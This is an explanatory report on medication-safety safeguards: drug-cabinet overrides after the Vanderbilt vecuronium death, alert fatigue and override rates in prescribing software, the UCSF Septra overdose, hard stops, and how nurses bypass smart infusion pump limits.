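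Vaught faced up to eight years in prison. In May 2022, Judge Jennifer Smith sentenced her to three years' probation and said the conviction would be erased if she completed it, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. The Board of Nursing had revoked her license in 2021, after the state health department closed her case without action and then reopened it.

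Vanderbilt told Murphey's family about the possible mix-up and later reached a settlement that barred them from discussing the death publicly. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, and a doctor told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. Regulators learned of the error in 2018 from an anonymous tip. The hospital's risk director, Diane Moat, testified that Vanderbilt had not thought a medication mix-up counted as neglect, which it was required to report, and that it had since changed its reporting practices.

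At the trial, state investigator Ramona Smith read out her summary of a 2019 meeting at which the health department had concluded that Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not punish the hospital because, according to one of its lawyers, it could do so only for gross negligence.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) threatened to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare agreement, effective December 9, 2018, unless the hospital corrected its failings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. Losing Medicare payments would have seriously harmed any large American hospital. CMS accepted the hospital's plan ten days before the deadline, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

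Under the plan, Vanderbilt rewrote its rules on monitoring patients who receive high-risk drugs and on who stays with them when they leave the ward. Nurses had to complete training on the new rules before their next shift, and managers were to review five patients' charts per unit every week for three months.

UF Health contrasts the case with a fatal error at its own hospital. Sebastian Ferrero, aged three, needed 5.75 grams of arginine for a growth hormone test, but the pharmacy sent two bottles containing 60 grams, and the nurse thought he should get both. He died two days later. The hospital told his parents, the state and the medical examiner, and settled with the family within months. Nobody lost a license or faced charges. The case involved no override, and UF Health is describing its own conduct in the best light. Still, the case shows that a hospital can take public responsibility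 for a fatal error without a prosecution.

### Five letters instead of two

The best-known change since Murphey's death is to the cabinet's search box. In 2019, ISMP began recommending that cabinets require nurses to type at least five letters of a drug's name during an override. Three letters would have been enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium, but not from verapamil, a heart drug that another nurse confused with Versed in a similar incident two years later.

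*At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (Kelman, 2022) found reports of at least seven other mix-ups or near misses in which staff had typed three letters or fewer, all since Vaught's arrest. In one, a nurse looking for ketamine, an anesthetic, took out ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, and the patient needed treatment. Another involved Versed and vecuronium, as in Vaught's case. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so the true number is certainly higher.

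Two companies, Omnicell and BD, make almost all the cabinets. Both changed their software but let hospitals decide how many letters a drug search requires. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default, so cabinets still accepted a single letter unless the hospital changed the setting. BD raised its default to three letters in 2019 and added an option to require up to five in 2022. ISMP's 2024 *Call to Action* notes that hospitals have to configure these settings themselves and may first need to update the software.

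Many had not done so by 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* reports that in a survey of 324 hospital pharmacy directors that year, about a third of hospitals required five or more characters and 67.4% required four or fewer. Nobody seems to have published a newer national count. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026) reports that both companies have updated their machines, but this does not show how many hospitals have turned the feature on.

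Some hospitals may hesitate to require a five-letter search because typing the extra letters slows nurses down. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals in Tennessee and Virginia, turned on the feature and found that staff misspelled morphine with an "f". So many misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, that the chain posted reminders. It kept the feature because it believed overstretched nurses needed the protection.

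Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes looking for the anti-inflammatory drug Solu-Medrol in a cabinet with the five-letter search, a safeguard against dangerous overrides. She had left out the hyphen, but before she realized this, she gave up and worked around the cabinet by taking the drug from an old cart that the hospital kept for power outages.

Five letters may also be too few. Cohen told Kelman that they would prevent nearly all such errors, because few cabinets hold two drugs whose names start with the same five letters. But ISMP's 2024 article cites a study of real hospital drug lists, in which the two most similar names on a list most often shared their first 14 characters. Among high-risk drugs, they most often shared six. These figures describe worst cases, and many of the pairs may be different forms of the same drug, so the figures don't show how often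 a five-letter search would fail. ISMP recommends five letters for now, but wants cabinets to narrow the list with each keystroke until only one drug is left.

### Paralyzing drugs and radiology scanners

Lehner thought hospitals should isolate dangerous drugs instead of making every drug harder to find. ISMP had recommended safer storage for paralyzing drugs in 2016, the year before Murphey died. By 2022, ISMP reported, many hospitals kept these drugs in sealed kits, wrapped the vials in red plastic or put "paralyzing agent" before the drug's name on screens and labels. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration also asked manufacturers to add another warning, in bold red type, to the main label of the carton and vial.

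Storing the drug in a sealed kit seems more promising than adding another label. ISMP had already received reports of practitioners who missed or misunderstood the warning on the cap. A nurse who has to break open a kit for inserting a breathing tube is more likely to realize that something is wrong.

Two other common safeguards would not have helped. The American Pharmacists Association's *Embracing technology in hospital pharmacy* reports that 78.7% of hospitals used cabinets with individually locked pockets and 92.6% scanned barcodes when restocking them. Both help to ensure that the nurse gets the drug chosen on the screen, but Vaught did get the drug she had chosen, which was the wrong one.

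Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list within about three months of the death. It kept rocuronium, another paralyzing drug, on the list because doctors need it immediately when a patient stops breathing. In November 2018, a pharmacist showed the inspectors how to get it by typing "RO" and choosing the drug, and a drawer opened with three vials inside. The bin had an orange warning sticker. Hospital officials told the inspectors that further restrictions could lead to deaths in an emergency. That concern is reasonable, but answering a question about whether the patient was on a ventilator would have taken only seconds.

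Scanning the vial in radiology could have caught the error, because its barcode would not have matched Murphey's order for Versed. Vanderbilt had planned to introduce scanning there before her death but still had not when the inspectors came. ISMP wrote in 2022 that many hospitals now required scanning in radiology, and the Inquirer reported in 2026 that many required wristband scans wherever patients receive drugs. Neither gave a number. Requiring scans doesn't guarantee that nurses do them, as the London wards showed.

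### Error reporting after the conviction

ISMP and the American Nurses Association warned that the conviction would make nurses hide their mistakes. This is plausible, because Vaught admitted the error immediately and described it repeatedly to investigators, and prosecutors used her admissions against her. ISMP pointed out that a nurse who takes out the wrong drug by override and harms nobody can easily keep quiet about it.

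These were predictions, and nobody seems to have measured whether reporting fell. Measuring it would be difficult, because a drop in reports could mean nurses were making fewer errors or admitting to fewer. Staff kept sending confidential reports to ISMP after Vaught's arrest, including the seven Kelman found, but most of these probably came before the verdict.

There is slightly more evidence that the case changed how nurses thought about overrides. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override the cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if this delayed a patient's care. One nurse's statement can't show how common this reaction was, but it does suggest a risk in punishing overrides, because some of the drugs that nurses get this way are urgent.

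In 2024, Kentucky's legislature responded to the case by unanimously passing a law that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. Such a law might make nurses more willing to speak up, but it would not have brought Murphey's death to light any sooner, because Vaught told the doctors that same afternoon and the hospital did not tell the state.

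## Prescribing alerts: why doctors dismiss most warnings

At Vaught's trial, prosecutors stressed the warnings she had bypassed at the drug cabinet. Doctors bypass far more warnings when they prescribe, often with good reason. Prescribing software checks each new order and warns the doctor if the drug looks unsafe for the patient. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and researchers often blame alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that are irrelevant or repeated.

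The warnings do some good overall. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government's healthcare quality agency (AHRQ), found moderately strong evidence that such software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Of the 69 studies covered in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 84% reported better prescribing, though most had weak designs. Warnings about drug interactions did worse, with improvements in only five of ten studies. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the benefit of these warnings to patients as unproven.

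### How an order triggers a warning

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, the software checks the order against the patient's record, using rules that usually come from a commercial supplier. The rules cover recorded allergies, interactions with the patient's other drugs, duplicate orders, and doses that are unsafe for the patient's age or kidney function. If the order breaks a rule, a warning window interrupts it. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, sometimes after picking a reason from a list.

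Broad rules miss fewer dangerous orders but produce more false alarms. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined a year of allergy warnings at a large Alabama hospital. The software there gave a warning in three situations:

- the drug was the one on the patient's allergy list
- the drug belonged to the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine
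- the drug belonged to a wider group that might cause a similar reaction, such as the diuretic furosemide for a patient allergic to the antibiotic Bactrim

In 2023, prescribers received 101,492 of these allergy warnings about 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the allergy list. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Many of the reactions recorded as allergies, such as nausea, don't usually involve the immune system.

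Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely turn off 52% to 70% of the warnings. This estimate assumes that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it, which the administration records alone can't confirm.

An important warning can also come at a bad time. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific task and getting an unrelated prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status.

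### How often doctors override

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated that doctors override 90% of interaction warnings (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

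Neither average is much use for predicting the override rate at a particular hospital. Rates in the individual studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and in the 2024 analysis almost all the variation between studies reflected real differences, not chance. Rates can be even higher for allergy warnings, and the Alabama prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

Most of these figures come from software logs, but observers have also seen high override rates in person. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards at an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 warnings. Nurses on the London wards likewise continued after most mismatch alerts.

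### When experts review the overrides

To find out whether doctors were right to override alerts, researchers ask pharmacists and other doctors to review patients' charts and judge each override against agreed criteria.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarizes one of the largest studies of dismissed warnings, by Nanji and colleagues. Doctors at one American teaching hospital overrode nearly 340,000 warnings in three years, about 73% of those they received. Reviewers considered about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of warning.

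The table compares those results with a later study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, includes both.

| Type of warning | Appropriate overrides, Nanji and colleagues | Appropriate overrides, Boston intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | – |
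| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Dose | – | 43.9% |

The difference in the kidney warnings probably has more to do with the software than the doctors. Nanji and colleagues studied a hospital's older, home-built system. The Boston hospital had recently replaced its own system with a commercial one, and the number of warnings had risen about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined there involved routine electrolytes such as potassium, which had not triggered these warnings in the old system.

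In the Boston units, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney warnings and only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Most of the kidney overrides were appropriate, but most of the few age-related ones were not. Override rates alone would have misled a manager about which overrides were more likely to be inappropriate.

Even doctors who override warnings unusually often may have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction warnings in primary care practices that had already removed many of the less important ones. Reviewers assessed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate.

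Inappropriate overrides may still put patients at risk. In the Boston study, patients had a definite or possible drug injury after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. But only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and most of the serious ones were changes in a heart tracing that signal a higher risk of dangerous rhythms. One patient died after a cardiac arrest that may have been related to an overridden warning.

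### A thousand warnings, fifty of which matter

Suppose doctors at a hospital receive 1,000 warnings, 50 of which point to a real danger, and dismiss 900. A 5% share of important warnings is realistic. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, though the researchers deliberately chose drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode.

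If doctors can't tell the important warnings from the others, they will dismiss 90% of both kinds. If they usually can, they might heed 45 of the 50 important ones.

| | Doctors can't tell | Doctors can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Important warnings heeded | 5 | 45 |
| Important warnings dismissed | 45 | 5 |
| Unimportant warnings heeded | 95 | 55 |
| Unimportant warnings dismissed | 855 | 895 |
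| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 95% | 99.4% |

The doctors in both columns override the same share of warnings, but those in the first miss nine times as many dangers. A perfect doctor would heed all 50 important warnings and override the rest, giving an override rate of 95%, which is higher than either pooled estimate.

The last row is a problem for the expert reviews. Doctors who dismissed warnings at random would still be right 95% of the time, because so few warnings matter. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore show only that the warnings are poor. To find out whether doctors can tell important warnings from unimportant ones, researchers also have to review the warnings doctors accepted and calculate what share of all the important warnings were dismissed.

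### Workload or repetition?

Doctors might ignore warnings because they have too much work, because too many warnings are uninformative, or because any warning becomes less effective with repetition. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested these explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

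The records covered three and a half years and included 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines and cancer screening. The researchers measured each clinician's workload by their number of patients and visits in a year. They couldn't judge the usefulness of more than a million alerts one by one, so they counted repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

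Clinicians with more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting a reminder. By this estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more per visit and 10% with two more. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop.

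These results favor uninformative alerts as the explanation, but they don't rule out workload. The number of visits in a year doesn't show whether a doctor was running late on a particular afternoon. The Dutch hospital study also found more workarounds where nurses had more patients.

Ignoring reminders may also cause some of the repetition. If a doctor ignores a reminder about a flu vaccine, it may well appear again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders would tend to receive more repeats.

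The evidence that repetition lowers acceptance is weaker for drug warnings because the clinicians accepted so few of them that the rate could hardly fall further. Physicians accepted 0.2% and nurse practitioners 0.9%. The link between repetition and acceptance was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance as clinicians got used to them. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

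Researchers rarely specify what counts as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a significant and lasting fall from a known baseline in how often clinicians respond appropriately.

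They also argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when clinicians override every kind of alert at a similar rate. This was the pattern at the Alabama hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians there told the researchers that they often expected a warning and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. In the Boston units, by contrast, the override rate ranged from 2.3% to 97.1% depending on the type of warning, so doctors were evidently still responding to the warnings' content.

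### The San Francisco overdose

In July 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He received 38½ tablets, which many accounts round to 39.

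The overdose began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order so that the dose would match the tablet. The doctor typed 160, meaning 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But the box was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, just under 39 kilograms. The doctor and then the pharmacist dismissed overdose warnings. *The Overdose*, which introduces a five-part series on the case, says that alerts are so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them.

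The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research program, then gave him the tablets, which filled half a cup. He later had a major seizure but recovered.

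The scan could not catch the mistake because the order itself was wrong. Levitt had noticed the problem without any software, and the scan seems to have reassured her. Lichtner and Dowding feared this effect, though a single case can't show how often it happens.

In an interview published by UCSF (2015), Robert Wachter, its chief of hospital medicine, said the error had happened in a "completely wired environment". The hospital could have set its software to block doses several times the published maximum, but had chosen not to.

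### Removing useless warnings

Hospitals can try to reduce dismissals by removing useless warnings or making important ones harder to dismiss. A few badly designed alerts may account for much of the problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 types of pop-up at the Mayo Clinic, excluding interaction and allergy warnings, and found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

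The largest source of overrides was a prompt to verify the drugs a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished, so better timing could prevent many of these interruptions. Four of the eight prompts that consistently produced the most overrides would be harder to remove because they existed to meet regulatory requirements.

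Removing bad warnings may not lower the override rate much, even if it helps doctors. If the hospital in the example above turned off 500 of its 950 unimportant warnings, a perfect doctor would still dismiss 450 of the 500 warnings that remained, or 90%. The 2024 analysis of interaction warnings also found high override rates even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of warnings. Hospitals would measure success better by tracking the number of interruptions and the share of important warnings that doctors heed.

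### Graded warnings in Shanghai

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai makes some warnings harder to dismiss than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
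|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

At the warning level, an online pharmacist could also review the doctor's reason, but the prescription went through if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions, so most of the effect must have come from the software. Having to give a reason probably made some doctors reconsider, while others may have found it easier to change the prescription.

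The mandatory level is a hard stop, so the 96.9% figure mainly confirms that the block worked. The reminders had almost no effect, at least by this measure.

But the differences between the levels may partly reflect which problems the hospital put in each, because it did not assign the levels at random and some problems are much easier to fix than others. Doctors withdrew or changed 67.8% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those where the drug did not seem to suit the diagnosis. The dose of a steroid nasal spray alone accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions stopped (37%), mostly after pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11.

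The study also counted every stopped prescription as a success, even though a rule can be wrong about a particular patient. It did not measure whether patients were better off. The hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of flagged prescriptions, which would have limited the harm from any bad rules at that level.

### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals shows what can go wrong with a stronger block. Brian Strom and colleagues published the trial in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes it. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and Septra, the antibiotic in the San Francisco case. Taking the two together makes serious bleeding much more likely.

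Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, which was already the hospital's practice. In the other group, the software refused the second order and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by either phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

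The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times the control group would have seen the same alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end. The decline suggests that clinicians can get used to even a forceful warning.

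However, four patients in the group with the block got a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, says none of the four was harmed. But the alerts had involved only 52 patients in that group, so one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed.

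The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. It had originally questioned the study's ethics for the opposite reason, that the control group would not get the new alert.

A complete block makes more sense for an order that no patient could need, such as 38 tablets of Septra at once. But some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, and blocking the combination for everyone will sometimes delay their treatment. It is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

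## Infusion pumps and bedside monitors: skipped limits and silenced alarms

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a vein at a set rate. Unlike prescribing warnings, which appear automatically, the pump's dose limits work only if the nurse chooses to use them. Nurses can therefore bypass this protection either by never turning it on or by dismissing its warnings.

### How a smart pump checks a dose

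An ordinary pump runs at whatever rate the nurse enters. If the nurse types 100 mL an hour instead of 10, the patient gets the drug ten times too fast. A smart pump has a drug library, which lists each drug's standard concentrations and the hospital's dose limits for it. The nurse picks the drug from the library and enters the dose, and the pump compares the dose with the limits.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of alert. At a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose and carry on. A rate-change alert appears when someone changes a rate by more than a set percentage, and the nurse can dismiss this too. At a hard limit, the pump blocks the dose, and the nurse has to reprogram it or stop using the drug library.

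The nurse can bypass the drug library by running the pump in basic mode and entering only a rate. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022) write in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations* that basic mode applies no dose limits and does not identify the drug. A hard limit on a pump is therefore weaker than a hard stop in prescribing software, because the nurse may be able to start again without it.

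A nurse can also bypass the pump's drug library by accident. NursingCenter (2018) describes a nurse who chose a calculation function instead of the drug's library entry. Nothing on the screen showed that the limits were off. She then selected "minute" instead of "hour", and for several hours the pump delivered 148 mL an hour instead of 2.5, without a dose warning. The patient was not harmed. The nurse had not ignored any alert, so training her to take alerts more seriously would not have prevented the error.

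### Skipping the limits and dismissing the warnings

Souza and colleagues analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. They all work for the pump maker Baxter, and the data come from a single type of pump.

| What happened | Number | Infusion went ahead unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse used basic mode, so the pump checked no limits | 542,051 infusions | All |
| Soft-limit alert | 1,256,976 alerts | 93.6% |
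| Rate-change alert | 2,574,738 alerts | 97.8% |
| Hard-limit alert | 289,650 alerts | None within the library |

Nurses used basic mode for only 3.9% of infusions, but they dismissed nearly all the warnings they could dismiss. Many of those warnings were probably useless. For example, a nurse who raises a drug's rate step by step to control a patient's blood pressure may set off a rate-change alert while following the doctor's order.

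Hard limits accounted for 68% of "good catches", the researchers' term for alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump. But the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, and the data do not show how many of the original doses would have harmed anyone.

A nurse who dismisses a warning has at least had a chance to see it, and the hospital can count the override. Basic mode gives no warning, and the hospital can't tell from the pump whether the dose was dangerous. If infusions in basic mode had broken hard limits as often as the others did, about 12,000 of them would have broken one without being blocked. This is only a rough guess, since nurses may use basic mode mostly for plain fluids.

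Nurses in a hospital can also use the drug library for nearly all infusions and still dismiss most of its alerts. ISMP wants nurses to use the library for at least 95% of infusions. Nurses dismissed 96.3% of dismissible alerts in hospitals that met this target and 96.9% in those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The share of infusions that nurses run through the pump's drug library varies widely. PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) summarizes a project at a children's hospital where the share was 46%. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, a review, includes a hospital where audits soon after the pumps arrived found that it was 99.6%.

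The two problems need different remedies. Dismissals call for the same measures as dismissed prescribing alerts, including hard limits for the most dangerous doses. To stop nurses from skipping the library, a hospital has to make it at least as convenient as typing a rate. More hard limits could in principle drive more nurses into basic mode, but Souza and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often a hospital's nurses hit hard limits and how often they used the library.

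Keeping the library up to date can help with both. At the children's hospital, updating it produced the largest increase in use and the largest fall in alerts. Ease of use matters too. Williams, Walgos and Karpala (2026), in *Usability of the Baxter Novum Syringe Pump in Rapid Turnover Procedural Areas*, report that anesthesia staff at their hospital used smart pumps in about three-quarters of cases in certain procedure areas, but used them less after a new model with usability problems arrived in June 2024.

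### An error in America, a discrepancy in England

Logs can't show whether the pump is delivering what the doctor ordered, so researchers also check pumps at the bedside. Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, examined 1,164 drug administrations to 478 patients at ten American hospitals and found at least one error in 60% of the administrations.

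Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, adapted this approach for 16 English hospital trusts. Pairs of local staff, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, compared 2,008 infusions with the doctors' orders and the hospital's rules. They found errors in 11.5%.

The American and English studies defined errors differently, so the fivefold difference in their error rates does not mean English nurses were five times as careful. The American researchers counted bypassing the pump or its library as an error. Lyons and colleagues separated errors from "discrepancies", a category for minor or deliberate departures that were unlikely to harm the patient, including workarounds. They put all 61 cases in which an English nurse bypassed the library in that category. Discrepancies of all kinds, many of them missing labels, affected 53%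 of infusions.

Whether bypasses count as errors also affects whether smart pumps seem to work. In England, 10.3% of the 640 infusions on smart pumps had an error, about the same as the 10.8% on ordinary pumps. Counting the 61 bypasses as errors could have raised the smart-pump rate to as much as 19.8%. That would be almost twice the rate for ordinary pumps, but only because ordinary pumps have no library to bypass.

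Potentially harmful errors are easier to compare. The American researchers found five (0.4% of administrations) and the English researchers found 23 (1.1%), so the English hospitals did slightly worse by this measure.

Each way of counting can be defended. Skog and colleagues, who also counted bypasses as errors, acknowledged that a bypass does not itself reach the patient but included it because the potential for harm is high. Lyons and colleagues wanted to recognize that nurses sometimes depart from the rules for the patient's benefit, such as by starting fluids when no doctor is available to prescribe them.

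But nurses' judgment can also be wrong. In one English case, a doctor deliberately prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient had poor kidney function. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over their usual three to five minutes. It seems best to report bypasses separately from treatment errors, because a patient who gets the right dose without a check has lost some protection but has not received the wrong treatment.

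The similar error rates for smart and ordinary pumps are less surprising given how often the smart pumps ran without the drug library. Nurses used it for 356 of the 640 infusions on smart pumps (56%). For a third of the infusions, the library had no suitable entry, so nurses could not have used it properly. They used it for 84% of the rest. Many errors were also of kinds that dose limits cannot catch, such as giving fluids that nobody had prescribed.

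The study could have missed some benefits, though, because the observers looked only at infusions already running and would not have seen a mistake that a pump had stopped earlier. A sample of 640 infusions is also too small to show much about rare, severe overdoses. The clearest difference was between infusions with a pump and those without one. Of the 163 infusions that ran by gravity alone, 21.5% had an error.

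### Sending the order straight to the pump

Automatic programming makes using the drug library the easy option. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes how it works at an 11-hospital system in the American Midwest. The nurse scans a barcode, and the electronic record sends the pharmacist-approved order to a specific channel on the pump. The nurse then reviews and accepts the settings on the pump's screen. The pump later sends the rates, volumes and times back to the record.

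The newest results come from six Texas hospitals that connected their infusion pumps to the electronic medical record in late 2022. Afaq and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in IVTeam's *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records*, compared pump data from before and after the change. Hard-limit alerts fell by 50.3% and soft-limit alerts by 30.4%, and library use rose to 96.1%. Automatic programming took an average of 1.6 steps, compared with 3.3 by hand, but nurses used it for only 53.4% of infusions.

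Fewer alerts probably mean that nurses made fewer typing mistakes. "Good catches" also fell, which is expected if there were fewer mistakes to catch. An abstract by VanHorn and colleagues (2024) on IVTeam reports that overrides of high-risk alerts at two children's hospitals in Kentucky dropped from 5,851 to 207, even though the hospitals gave more infusions in the second period.

The effect on errors that reach patients is less certain. In a study funded by the pump manufacturer BD, Skog and colleagues observed 350 infusions at three San Diego hospitals before the change and 367 about a year after it. Library use rose only from 92% to 94.4%. Administration errors fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, a drop that could be due to chance. Errors with high-risk drugs fell from 12.8 to 6.8 per 100, which probably was not due to chance.

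After the change, nurses still programmed 30% of the infusions by hand, and most of the errors involved manual programming. The table shows the main types of error.

| Error after the change | 111 infusions programmed by hand | 256 programmed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed drug not given | 46 | 1 |
| Drug given without an order | 21 | 3 |
| Library bypassed | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong rate or dose | 9 | 7 |
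| Wrong library entry | 3 | 7 |

The first three rows make automatic programming look better than it is. A pump can't receive settings for a drug that nobody has connected to it, and without an order there is normally nothing to send. Automatic programming also turns on the library by design, so a nurse who uses it can't bypass the library.

Wrong rates and doses are a fairer test. They occurred in 8.1 of every 100 infusions programmed by hand and 2.7 of every 100 programmed automatically. The difference is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and nurses may have programmed the more difficult infusions by hand. Wrong library entries were equally common with both methods, at 2.7 per 100.

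Reviews find little other evidence. In *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (2025), Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, who all work for BD, found only three studies that compared errors before and after the change. Two of these separately counted the errors that automatic programming could affect, which fell by 15.4% in one study and 54.8% in the other. None of the three measured injuries to patients. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (2026), Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues included five studies of connected pumps and judged all of them to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because none had a control group.

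Automatic programming also creates a new way for the safeguard to fail. At the Midwestern system, software upgrades stopped the ordered rate from reaching the pumps. Staff reported the problem, but whoever handled the first inquiries dismissed the idea that the upgrades were to blame. Pump data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. Giuliano and colleagues warn that nurses may go back to manual programming and workarounds if hospitals don't fix such problems quickly.

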